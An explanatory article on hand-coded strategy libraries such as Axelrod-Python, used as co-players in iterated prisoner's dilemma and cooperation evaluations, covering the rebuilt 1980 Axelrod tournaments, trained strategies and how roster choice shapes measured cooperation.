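# Hand-coded strategy libraries as co-players in cooperation evaluations

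## What a scripted co-player is and what it measures

A scripted co-player is a game partner or opponent that follows rules a person wrote. Researchers in psychology, game theory and artificial intelligence pair scripted co-players with a person or program, called the tested agent, to find out whether that agent cooperates and how well it works with others. The best-known script, tit for tat, is one sentence long: "cooperate first, then copy the other player's previous move." Other scripts are longer programs, such as one that controls a cook in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and serve dishes together. The co-players that a tested agent meets in one evaluation are its roster.

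Evaluators need co-players because an agent can't cooperate alone. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) summarises cooperation in evolutionary theory as bearing a cost that lets someone else benefit. The choice of co-player also matters, because an agent that cooperates with everyone and an agent that cooperates only with cooperators behave identically until they meet a defector. Some measures build this dependence into the score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) placed language-model agents in scenarios where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash, and scored the agent under test by the share of the population that played jointly cooperative strategies. The designers had classified the possible strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative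 beforehand, so an agent's score depends on their view of cooperation as well as on its co-players.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the vocabulary comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Other payoffs also work, as long as they keep this order and a pair scores more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other (here, 3 + 3 > 5 + 0).

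A cooperative move can be interpreted in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes one reading in which the game models situations where rational, selfish agents find it hard to work for their common good, and a slightly different one in which it models a choice between selfishness and socially desirable altruism. An evaluator will see frequent cooperation as a sign of good sense on the first reading and of kindness on the second.

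In the iterated version the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other. Five ways of playing it matter here:

- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore what the other player does.
- *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the match.
- A *coin-flipper* chooses at random in every round.

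Each of these is a memory-one strategy, defined by an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For tit for tat, the probabilities are 1 after mutual cooperation, 0 after cooperating with a defector, 1 after defecting on a cooperator and 0 after mutual defection. For the coin-flipper, all four are one half. Other probabilities produce subtler strategies, including some that extort the other player.

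Researchers sometimes add noise, a small chance that a chosen move flips into its opposite. Without noise, two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, but after one flipped move they take turns defecting until another flip changes the pattern.

### Ten rounds against two scripts

The simplest summary of a match is the cooperation rate, which is the number of rounds in which a player cooperated divided by the number of rounds so far. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses this formula and recomputes the rate after every round of its experiments with language models to track how it changes. The table below gives the cooperation rate and points for each of the five strategies when it plays ten rounds against always cooperate and ten against always defect. The coin-flipper's figures are expected values; in a single ten-round match it will often cooperate four or six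 times instead of five, and sometimes the difference will be larger.

| Player | Rate against always cooperate | Rate against always defect | Average rate | Points, both matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Tit for tat | 100% | 10% | 55% | 39 |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 10% | 55% | 39 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60 |

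Tit for tat cooperates 10% of the time against always defect because it cooperates on its opening move, before it has seen a defection. Its average of 55% is close to the coin-flipper's 50%, although tit for tat responds to its partner and the coin-flipper does not. The two differ in conditional cooperation, which is a player's cooperation rate after the other has cooperated minus its rate after the other has defected. This difference is 100 percentage points for tit for tat and zero for the coin-flipper. Measuring it requires both scripts, because each one exposes the tested agent to only cooperation or only defection.

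The average also depends on which strategies are in the roster. Tit for tat averages 91% with nine copies of always cooperate and one of always defect, but 19% with the proportions reversed. The coin-flipper averages 50% with either roster. A roster is therefore most useful when the evaluator reports a separate result for each co-player, and a single average means little unless the evaluator also publishes the mixture behind it.

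Points are an even worse measure of cooperativeness. Always defect comes first with 60 because it earns 5 points in every round against one of its two partners and would earn less by cooperating with the other. Defecting in every round is the best response to this roster, meaning the play that earns the most against it.

Tit for tat and grim trigger share every figure in the table, so these two probes cannot distinguish a forgiving player from an unforgiving one. A third script, which defects only in round 3, can. Against it, tit for tat retaliates once, in round 4, and finishes with a cooperation rate of 90%, while grim trigger defects from round 4 to the end and finishes with 30%. Evaluators have to think of a question before they can add a script that tests it.

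### Programmed partners in early psychology

Psychologists tested people against these same scripts in the 1960s. In *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Keiffer and Deutsch recruited 192 people from Teachers College at Columbia University and from Actors' Equity in New York. Each participant or group played 120 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. They expected to meet a different person every 30 rounds, but a programmed strategy supplied the other side's moves in 90 of the 120 rounds. The three programs were called Unconditional Benevolence (always cooperate), Conditional Benevolence (tit for tat) and Unconditional Malevolence (always defect).

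In the ordinary two-person game, participants cooperated on average in 17.2 of the first 30 rounds against always cooperate, in 21.7 against tit for tat and in 8.0 against always defect. Each mean comes from only six people, and individuals varied widely. Against always cooperate, they ranged from 1 cooperative choice to 30. Keiffer and Deutsch's explanation was that a partner who cooperates unconditionally rewards whatever choice the participant starts with, and so gives no reason to change. Tit for tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection, and five of the six people who met it cooperated in at least 19 rounds.

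The participants also wrote down what they expected the other side to do in every round. This let Keiffer and Deutsch separate two motives for defecting that a plain cooperation rate mixes together. Their exploitation ratio is a person's defection rate in rounds where they expected cooperation, and their defence ratio is the defection rate in rounds where they expected defection. In five of the six versions of the game, the exploitation ratio was highest against the unconditional cooperator.

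Two further results bear on how far a script can replace a person. Participants who faced a real opponent in the two-person game cooperated in only 11.8 rounds on average, well below the figures for either friendly script, although across all the games Keiffer and Deutsch found no significant difference between real opponents and tit for tat. They also found that earlier partners affected how people played with later ones, so they had to discard 90 of the 120 rounds to get clean comparisons. An evaluator can reset a computer program between matches, but not a person.

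Small changes in a script also mattered. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had 41 young West Germans play a computer that copied their last move with a probability of either 5/8 or 7/8, and otherwise did the opposite. Mutual cooperation paid 5 pfennigs each and mutual defection nothing, while a lone defector won 8 and a lone cooperator lost 3. Against the 7/8 copier, steady cooperation earns on average 7/8 × 5 − 1/8 × 3 = 4 pfennigs a round and steady defection earns 1/8 × 8 = 1. Against the 5/8 copier, cooperation earns 2 and defection earns 3. The two strategies earn the same at a copying probability of 11/16, so the best response is to always cooperate with the 7/8 copier and always defect against the 5/8 copier, although both loosely play tit for tat.

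People partly followed the incentive. Excluding the first and last rounds, they cooperated 48.5% of the time with the 7/8 copier and 30.3% with the 5/8 copier, and 35 of the 41 cooperated more with the 7/8 copier. A hint that the computer might be reacting to their moves raised cooperation with both, even though cooperating with the 5/8 copier lost money.

By 1971, experiments of this kind were common enough for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* to print a 35-page survey, Oskamp's *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Pool and Grofman call comprehensive. The political scientist Robert Axelrod then had scripts play each other in computer tournaments. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the second tournament, which had 62 entrants.

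### Scripted, learned and human partners

AI researchers can choose between scripted partners, partners that learned their behaviour, and people. Learned partners are mainly trained in one of two ways. Some play a game repeatedly for reward, often against copies of themselves (self-play), and others imitate records of human games (behaviour cloning). *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses six trained agents as partners, one of them behaviour-cloned. The researchers build their own agent with the help of one partner and test it with the other five, repeating this for each of the six. These five are held-out partners, meaning the tested agent never played with them in training.

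Holding partners out of training matters because an agent can become good with one partner and poor with others. Attig and colleagues describe this pattern in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. Agents that train with a single partner typically do well with that partner but make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. Cross-play pairs an agent with one developed separately, so it exposes this weakness, which self-play hides.

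Learned partners can behave more like humans than a handful of rules can, but researchers can't read the rules a learned partner follows, and a partner trained to imitate people is limited by the quality of the records it learned from. Some researchers therefore test an agent with learned partners before testing it with people. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), the agent plays first with partners cloned from human pairs and then with human participants, with whom it earned 22% to 47% more joint reward than HiPT, a rival method.

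Most evaluators ultimately care about how agents cooperate with people, but human studies are slow. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants each played six episodes of Overcooked, one with each method under comparison. The median session took 34 minutes and paid $11, for a total of about $800. Ethical approval and recruitment are heavier burdens than the payments, and an evaluator cannot retest the same people as if for the first time. However, the researchers could ask participants questions that no script can answer, such as whether the agent got in the way or was frustrating to play with.

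### Disposition and skill

Evaluators use rosters for two purposes. In the prisoner's dilemma, they usually want to measure the agent's disposition, such as whether it returns cooperation, forgives a lapse, or exploits a partner who never retaliates. In Overcooked or Hanabi, the players share a score, so none of them can gain by betrayal. That score measures the agent's skill at working with partners, not whether it is selfish or kind.

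The questionnaires that Attig and colleagues developed draw on two theories that roughly match these purposes. Evolutionary cooperation theory deals with costs and benefits, while joint activity theory traces good teamwork to common ground, partners' ability to predict each other and their readiness to adjust. To check the questionnaires, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. Attig and colleagues expected people to rate the rule-based agent higher than the learned one because its rules came from human play and its moves should be easier to anticipate. By that reasoning, legible rules help the person playing with the agent as well as the researcher reading its code.

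### Properties of a script as an instrument

The most obvious advantage of a script is that it is easy to read. Anyone can check tit for tat's 10% by hand, and when a tested agent does something odd, the evaluator knows exactly what it was reacting to. Scripts are also repeatable, because a fixed rule always responds the same way to the same moves, though a rule with random elements needs a recorded random seed.

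But scripts are narrow, since a few rules cover only a small part of what partners do. In one small experiment, people cooperated for 11.8 rounds with real opponents and 21.7 with tit for tat, so a single script can differ considerably from the people it replaces. Scripts are also exploitable, some trivially, as always defect's 60 points show.

Overfitting to a known roster is harder to spot. Suppose an agent has learned that its partner will be either always cooperate or tit for tat. It can defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2, then identify the partner from its round 2 move. If the partner cooperated, it must be always cooperate, and the agent defects from then on. If the partner defected, it must be tit for tat, and the agent keeps cooperating. Over two matches of ten rounds, one against each partner, this earns 48 + 29 = 77 points, against 60 for an agent that always cooperates.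 Against grim trigger, which was not in its roster, the same agent earns 5 points in the first round, mistakes the retaliation for tit for tat's, and cooperates for the rest of the match while grim trigger keeps defecting. It finishes with 5 points, while cooperating from the start would have earned 30.

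## The Axelrod library and the rebuilt 1980 tournament

Evaluators who want more than a few scripts can use Axelrod-Python, a free software library with over 200 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Vincent Knight, a mathematician at Cardiff University, started it in 2015 and named it after Robert Axelrod. *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) explains why the field needed it. Of the five computer tournaments from 1979 to 2012 that the paper lists, only Axelrod's second had its full source code available, and nobody had properly documented or tested that code. Researchers also tended to test new strategies against opponents they had picked themselves, and some revised a strategy without changing its name. The library's developers wanted it to make past research easy to reproduce, become the standard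 tool for new research, and let anyone contribute a strategy easily.

### How the library works

Each strategy in the library is a short Python class with a name, a set of labels, and one function that returns C (cooperate) or D (defect) each round. Grim trigger, which the library calls Grudger, needs only two instructions. The labels record how many past rounds the strategy uses, whether it makes random choices, and whether it reads or tampers with other players' code. Researchers can use them to select, for example, every strategy that looks only at the previous round.

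A match pairs two players for a given number of rounds. A tournament is a collection of matches, normally one for each possible pair. Researchers can repeat the tournament many times, add noise, end matches at random, or change how the program chooses the pairs. Setting a seed, a number that determines every random choice, lets others rerun the tournament and get the same result.

The library's package page demonstrates this with a five-player tournament. Always defect finishes first, followed by grim trigger, tit for tat, always cooperate and a coin-flipper. Always defect also scored the most points in the ten-round matches above.

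Each contributed strategy must come with a test that lists the moves the strategy should make in particular situations. Axelrod-Python's *Writing tests for the new strategy* uses tit for tat as its example. Against always defect, tit for tat should play C, D, D, D. Against a partner that alternates between C and D, it should play C, C, D, C. Tests against the coin-flipper fix the random seed so that it makes the same moves every time. The tests run automatically whenever a contributor adds features.

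In 2016 the library had 139 strategies from 26 contributors, including a 15-year-old school student and an undergraduate with little programming experience. The current release, version 4.14.0, has over 200 according to the package page, and Knight puts the figure above 250. An exact count would mean little, because some strategies are special cases of others. The developers test the library on Python versions 3.8 to 3.10 and report that their tests run 100% of the lines of code, up from 99.73% in 2016.

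### Rebuilding the first tournament from descriptions

Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat won Axelrod's first tournament, which had 14 entries plus a strategy that flipped a coin. In the blog post *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight (2025) recalls asking Axelrod whether any of the original code still existed. Axelrod replied, "I don't have the first round. But the second round is on-line."

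The library's developers rewrote the first tournament's entries from the descriptions in Axelrod's 1980 report, some of which were incomplete. One entry, by a graduate student whose name Axelrod withheld, began with a 30% chance of cooperating and adjusted it every ten moves. Axelrod called the adjustment complex but did not explain it, and wrote that the chance often stayed between 30% and 70%. The library's version picks a chance at random from that range.

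Tit for tat usually doesn't win the rebuilt tournament. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (Knight, 2019) reports that it came eighth out of 15 strategies over 500 repetitions, and that only three strategies kept their original ranks. The top eight scored so similarly that chance can decide the winner when each pair plays only five matches, as in Axelrod's tournament. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* reports runs with three different seeds, each with a different winner, one of which is tit for tat.

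Knight suggested that the library's versions might differ from the lost originals, or that Axelrod had not repeated the matches often enough. Without the code, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Axelrod's broader conclusion held up better than his ranking. When Knight simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, the top eight, including tit for tat, all survived and ended up cooperating with each other almost all the time.

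A strategy description that looks exact can still be coded in two different ways. Beaufils and colleagues published a strategy called Gradual in 1997. It answers the opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on, and cooperates twice after each punishment. The description leaves unclear whether to count the opponent's defections during a punishment. The library has one version that counts them and one that does not, and Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* explains that one of Gradual's inventors alerted the developers to the difference. The version that ignores those defections reproduces the scores published in 1997 against 11 of 12 opponents, and the exception is an opponent that chooses each move by coin flip.

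### Running the second tournament's original code

The strategies from the second tournament survive, but not the final program that ran them. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe how they revived the tournament in a paper with the same title as Knight's post. Their field has 63 strategies, one more than the 62 entrants in Axelrod's report, presumably because it includes the coin-flipper that he added. The code is in Fortran, an early programming language, in a single file on a University of Michigan web page last updated in 1996.

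The library lists Python versions for only 24 of the 63 strategies, and the Fortran is the only surviving description of several others. Rewriting the strategies could have introduced the same kinds of error as in the first tournament, so Knight and colleagues ran the original Fortran. They removed the web formatting, made the small changes that modern compilers require, and gave each strategy its own file.

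Each strategy is a function that receives six numbers: the opponent's last move, the round number, both players' scores so far, a random number between 0 and 1, and the player's own last move. It returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Tit for tat returns the opponent's last move. In round 1, the program sets both players' last moves to cooperate, as the original code did.

Knight and colleagues connected these functions to the library with an adapter, a Python class that behaves like any other strategy. In each round, the adapter takes the six numbers from the match record, passes them to the Fortran function, and plays the move the function returns.

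Knight and colleagues also had to work out how long the matches were. Axelrod had told entrants that each move would have a 0.346% chance of ending the game, which gives a median length of 200 moves and no known final round in which to defect safely. In practice he drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four, 63, 77, 151 and 308, and gives the average as 151. Five matches with that average total 755 moves, and the four listed lengths total 599, so the team set the fifth at 156. If Axelrod rounded his average, any length from 154 to 158 would fit.

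### Results of 25,000 reruns

Axelrod ran his tournament once, and the random numbers he used have not survived. Because many entries make random choices, Knight and colleagues reran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the reruns. An entry by Otto Borufsen, called k42r in the file, came first in about 31%, and seven other entries won the rest.

Tit for tat ranks first with an average of 2.878 points a round, and k42r, Borufsen's entry, ranks second with 2.861. Axelrod had reported it in third place. Borufsen's entry mostly plays tit for tat, but it can also break out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent seems random or hostile.

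Forty of the 63 entries changed rank, most by one to three places, and the same entry finished last as in 1980. Two entries moved ten places. Tester rose from 46th to 36th, and Champion, named after its author, Danny Champion, fell from 2nd to 12th.

Champion cooperates for ten rounds and plays tit for tat for the next 15. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated in less than 60% of rounds, and a random number exceeds the opponent's cooperation rate. The Fortran function receives only the opponent's last move, so Champion keeps its own count of the opponent's cooperative moves. The code never resets this count at the start of a match, so depending on the compiler, it can carry over from one match to the next.

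Suppose Champion plays 151 rounds against always cooperate and then meets always defect. Its count of the opponent's cooperations starts the second match at 151 instead of zero. In round 26, Champion divides that count by the number of rounds played and gets a cooperation rate of nearly 600%. It keeps cooperating because the rate does not fall below 60% until after round 250. With the count reset, Champion would defect against always defect almost every time from round 26 on.

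Knight and colleagues added a line that resets the count, and the corrected Champion finished 12th. Nobody knows whether the error affected Axelrod's published results. If his program ran each match separately, the count would have started from zero every time.

The error alone therefore does not explain the fall. Knight and colleagues also suggest that Axelrod may have run a modified version of Champion, that an older compiler may have interpreted the code differently, or that his tournament had too few repetitions to average out luck. Luck seems the least likely explanation, because Champion outscored the new second- and third-placed entries in only one of the 25,000 reruns. The fall looks smaller in points than in rank, since Champion averages 2.791 points a round, 0.07 behind k42r in second place.

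### Five opponents that predict the overall score

Axelrod also looked for a small set of opponents that would predict how well a strategy did against the whole field. He fitted an equation that estimates a strategy's average score from its scores against five entries, which he called representative strategies:

average score = 0.795 + 0.202 × (score against S6) + 0.198 × (Reversed State Transition) + 0.110 × (Ruler) + 0.086 × (Tranquilizer) + 0.072 × (Tester)

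For example, the equation predicts an average of 2.80 for a strategy that earns 3 points a round against each of the five. Axelrod reported an R² of 0.979, so the five scores accounted for 97.9% of the variation in average scores. Knight and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to their reruns and got an R² of 0.957. They also tried larger and smaller sets of opponents and found little improvement beyond five.

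Five well-chosen scripts gave almost the same information as 63, which is encouraging for evaluators who can run only a small roster. A likely reason is that most of the entries cooperate with each other and earn 3 points a round. The differences between them appear mainly against the few opponents that test them.

However, Axelrod could pick the five only because he already had the results of the full tournament, which an evaluator who picks five scripts in advance does not have. The equation also predicts points rather than cooperativeness. Both R² values measure its fit to the strategies used to build it, so they do not show how well it would predict a new strategy's score.

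### Changing the roster

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. The library has 209 strategies that were not in his second tournament, for a total of 272 with the original 63. The researchers played every pairing, with 250 repetitions of each match length, and calculated the results of smaller tournaments from the stored matches. This let them check every way of adding one to four of the new strategies to the original 63, nearly 79 million tournaments.

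| Newcomers added | Possible tournaments | Tit for tat first | k42r first | A newcomer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Knight and colleagues describe the 85% in the first row as an increase in tit for tat's chance of winning, but the earlier 63% is a share of reruns with different random numbers, while the 85% is a share of possible newcomers. Tit for tat has the highest score in the original field when scores are averaged over many repetitions. The first row therefore means that 32 of the 209 newcomers would have moved tit for tat out of first place if added, although none of them would have won. In 31 of those cases the winner is k42r.

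It is unclear why tit for tat does worse with three newcomers than with two or four. Its general resilience is easier to explain, because entrants to the second tournament knew that it had won the first, and many wrote strategies that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The average cooperation rate in the second tournament was 75%. Knight concludes in his post that "[g]eneralising from that tournament is a mistake."

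Other changes to the tournament hurt tit for tat more. With 1% noise, about three moves flip in an average match (2 players × 151 moves × 1%). The average cooperation rate falls from 75% to 65%, and many mid-ranked entries move to the top. The winner cooperates 61% of the time and tit for tat 70%. Borufsen's k42r comes only 10th but still finishes ahead of tit for tat, which cannot end a run of alternating defections. Knight and colleagues point out that this comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants might have added error handling if they had known about the noise.

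Tit for tat also loses its lead when the roster includes the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. It comes fourth, behind k42r in second place and two variants of tit for tat, both more forgiving, in first and third.

In the full tournament with 272 strategies, k42r is the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Automated training produced 11 of the 15 strategies above it. The two versions of Gradual, which differ because of an ambiguous sentence from 1997, come 9th and 14th. The original entries do better with noise, and the best of them comes 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more complex entries had features that were little use in Axelrod's cooperative field but help when opponents are varied and errors occur.

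Measured cooperation also depends on which strategies are in the tournament. Tit for tat cooperated in 92% of rounds in the rebuilt 1980 tournament, 89% after Stewart and Plotkin's strategies were added, and 73% in Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament.

### What readable code and tests guarantee

Researchers can check what a strategy does by reading the shared code. Before the library, they often had to guess from a paragraph of description. Strategies can change between releases, so the version number matters. Version 4.3.0, from August 2018, fixed a bug in the "lookerup" players, according to Axelrod-Python's *Releases*. A strategy from that family had led the library's own tournament two years earlier.

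Tests protect against accidental changes, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. Even when tests run every line of the code, a line can still be wrong in some situations. Champion's error would pass any single-match test, because the count starts at zero the first time the program runs. A test has to play two matches in a row to reveal it. The code had been publicly available since at least 1996, and the line that corrects the error is dated 2017.

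A test also checks the code against its programmer's understanding of the rule. Both versions of Gradual pass their tests, and so does the stand-in for the anonymous student's entry, though it may play quite differently from the program that Axelrod ran. The Fortran code for the second tournament removes most of this doubt about that tournament's entries, except where the surviving file may differ from the final version.

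Code and tests can't show that a roster suits an evaluator's purpose. Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs to score points against each other, and nobody asked for programs that imitate people or expose an uncooperative player. An evaluator who uses all 63 programs gets partners that cooperate three-quarters of the time, and most of the clearly uncooperative ones are at the bottom of the ranking.

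## Strategies trained to beat the Axelrod library

Because the Axelrod library is public, anyone can search for the strategy that scores highest against it. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They chose several general forms that a strategy can take, had a computer try thousands of versions of each, and kept those that scored best against the library's strategies. The library now includes these trained strategies, and most of the strategies that ranked above the 1980 entries in the 272-strategy tournament were of this kind.

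### Lookup tables and state machines

A lookup table lists every situation a strategy distinguishes and gives one move for each. The best table that Harper and colleagues found uses six past moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's latest two, and the player's own latest two. Each move is either cooperate or defect, so the table has 2⁶ = 64 rows. In one row, the move might be to defect if the opponent opened with two cooperations but has just defected twice against a cooperating player. Because the opponent's first two moves remain inputs for the whole match, a defection in round 1 can still affect the strategy's move in round 150.

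There are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) ways to fill in such a table. Tit for tat is the one with C in the 32 rows where the opponent has just cooperated and D in the other 32. When Harper and colleagues limited the table to the previous round, the search produced grim trigger.

A finite-state machine has a set of states, and its rules use the current state and the opponent's last move to determine what it plays and which state it enters next. Grim trigger needs only two states. It cooperates in the first until the opponent defects, then moves to the second, where it defects forever. The largest machines that Harper and colleagues trained have 16 states and therefore 32 rules, one for each combination of state and opponent's move. A machine's state can preserve the effect of any earlier move for the rest of the match, whereas a lookup table ignores everything between the opening and the last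 two rounds.

Harper and colleagues also trained small neural networks, hidden Markov models (state machines that choose moves and next states according to set probabilities), and lookup tables that contain probabilities instead of fixed moves. The neural networks take in 17 facts about the match so far, such as the number of times the opponent has defected.

### The evolutionary search

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm that, by default, works with 40 candidate strategies at a time. Each candidate plays many matches against every opponent in the training pool. The algorithm keeps the 10 with the highest average scores and replaces the other 30 with new candidates, made by combining parts of existing ones and changing some entries at random, with a mutation rate of 10%. It repeats this for 500 generations, testing about 15,000 candidates in total (40 + 499 × 30), a tiny fraction of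 the possible 64-row tables. For the tables of probabilities, Harper and colleagues instead used particle swarm optimisation, in which the candidates gradually shift towards the best settings found so far.

Harper and colleagues call these training methods reinforcement learning, but the strategies stop learning before the tournament begins and then follow fixed rules, as tit for tat does. Anyone can print the 64 rows of a trained table, but reading them explains much less than reading tit for tat's one-sentence rule, because no person chose any row for a reason.

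### Results against 176 strategies

The main tournament had 176 strategies, 53 of which make random choices. Each pair played 200 rounds, and Harper and colleagues repeated the tournament 50,000 times. They left out strategies that use the length of the match or inspect an opponent's code.

The top 11 strategies were all trained. The best lookup table averaged 2.955 points a round, and the best hand-designed strategy, DBS, came 12th with 2.857, a difference of about 20 points over a 200-round match. Tit for tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

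These rankings use average points, and none of the 15 highest-scoring strategies is among the 15 that won the most matches. Always defect outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, while the best lookup table did so in only 48. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, had already argued from a reanalysis of Axelrod's first tournament that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, its payoffs and how success was measured.

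The three best trained strategies never defect first. They cooperate throughout with other strong strategies, and they retaliate quickly when a weaker one defects. The search rewarded only points, so this niceness emerged from training without being a goal. Harper and colleagues suggest that harsh retaliation by several opponents in the training pool may partly explain why the search did not produce more exploitative strategies.

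### A ten-round probe

A larger version of the earlier two-partner example shows how a roster can make niceness pay or not. Suppose a program knows that it will play ten rounds against each of always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger, but not in which order. As before, it defects in round 1 to find out which partner it has met:

1. If the partner also defects in round 1, it must be always defect. The program defects until the end.
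2. Otherwise the program cooperates in round 2. If the partner cooperates too, it has ignored the defection and must be always cooperate. The program defects from round 3 on.
3. If the partner defects in round 2, it is either tit for tat or grim trigger. The program cooperates again in round 3. Tit for tat returns to cooperation in that round and grim trigger does not.
4. The program then cooperates with tit for tat until round 9 and defects in round 10, when tit for tat can no longer respond. Against grim trigger it defects from round 4 on.

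The table gives the program's points in each phase, with tit for tat's total against the same partner for comparison.

| Partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 | Probing program | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 48 | 30 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Tit for tat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 31 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 30 |
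| All four | | | | | | 101 | 99 |

The probing program wins by 2 points because it defects against tit for tat in round 10. Without that defection, it would earn 29 points against tit for tat, and the two totals would be equal at 99. A version of tit for tat that also defected in round 10 would total 105, so probing is not the best way to use the program's knowledge here.

The program scores 18 points more than tit for tat against always cooperate, 18 fewer against grim trigger, and 1 more against each of the other two. It outscores tit for tat by 89 to 69 if the evaluator drops grim trigger from the roster, but trails by 113 to 129 if the evaluator adds a second grim trigger. A search for the highest score would therefore favour early defection or patience depending only on how many copies of grim trigger the roster contains.

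The total scores also don't show how differently the two players behave. Over the 40 rounds with the original roster, the program cooperates 11 times (28%) and tit for tat 31 times (78%), but their scores differ by only 2 points.

### Noise

Harper and colleagues ran a second tournament in which each move had a 5% chance of flipping. The table compares some of the leading strategies in the two tournaments.

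| Strategy | Points a round without noise | Points a round with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, 64 rows | 2.955 (1st) | Outside the top 15 |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 (2nd) | 2.392 (6th) |
| State machine, 16 states | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| State machine, 16 states, trained with noise | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Neural network, 5 nodes, trained with noise | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
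| DBS | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |

DBS, which Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed for noisy games, won at least three-quarters of the noisy tournaments. It models how the opponent plays to judge whether an unexpected move was deliberate or an accident. DBS takes about six times as much computing time as the 16-state machine trained with noise. With its default setting for the expected amount of noise, it does not win at 1% noise.

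The best lookup table probably drops out of the top 15 because its moves depend on so little of the match. Harper and colleagues point out that the last two rounds may contain a probing defection, an apology or a retaliation, and an accidental move caused by noise can look like any of them. The 16-state machine trained with noise did well in both tournaments, which suggests that varied training conditions can partly make up for what the fixed pool of opponents leaves out.

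### Overlap between training and test opponents

The tournament mostly tested the trained strategies against opponents they had faced in training. Harper and colleagues trained most of them on version 2.2.0 of the library, from December 2016, and ran the tournament with version 2.13.0, from June 2017. The older version lacked DBS and several other opponents but already included the great majority of the field. The rankings average over familiar and unfamiliar opponents.

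This limits what the paper's main result implies about skill in general, but the result still stands that a search can beat every hand-designed strategy in a known collection. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents, and that the top strategies sometimes change places as the library grows because they aren't retrained automatically. Testing with held-out partners would separate general skill from familiarity with the training opponents.

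Researchers still train agents against lists of classic strategies. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, from December 2025, rewards agents both for their own points and for outscoring the opponent. The resulting strategy, memory-two bilateral reciprocity, uses the last two rounds and earned more than nearly all the strategies in the study. As with Harper and colleagues' winners, this result depends on which strategies the study included.

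### Over 45,000 tournaments with random rosters

Running tournaments with thousands of different rosters can show how much a ranking depends on the roster. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew about 11,400 random rosters of 3 to 195 players from 195 library strategies. Each roster played four tournaments, for a total of over 45,000: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one in which each round had some chance of being the last, and one with both noise and a random ending.

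To compare results across tournaments of different sizes, Glynatsi and colleagues divided each strategy's rank, counted from 0, by its number of opponents. The winner scores 0 and the last-placed strategy scores 1. A strategy's overall result is its median score across tournaments. Tit for tat's median in the fixed-length tournaments without noise is 0.34, so it typically finishes about a third of the way down the field.

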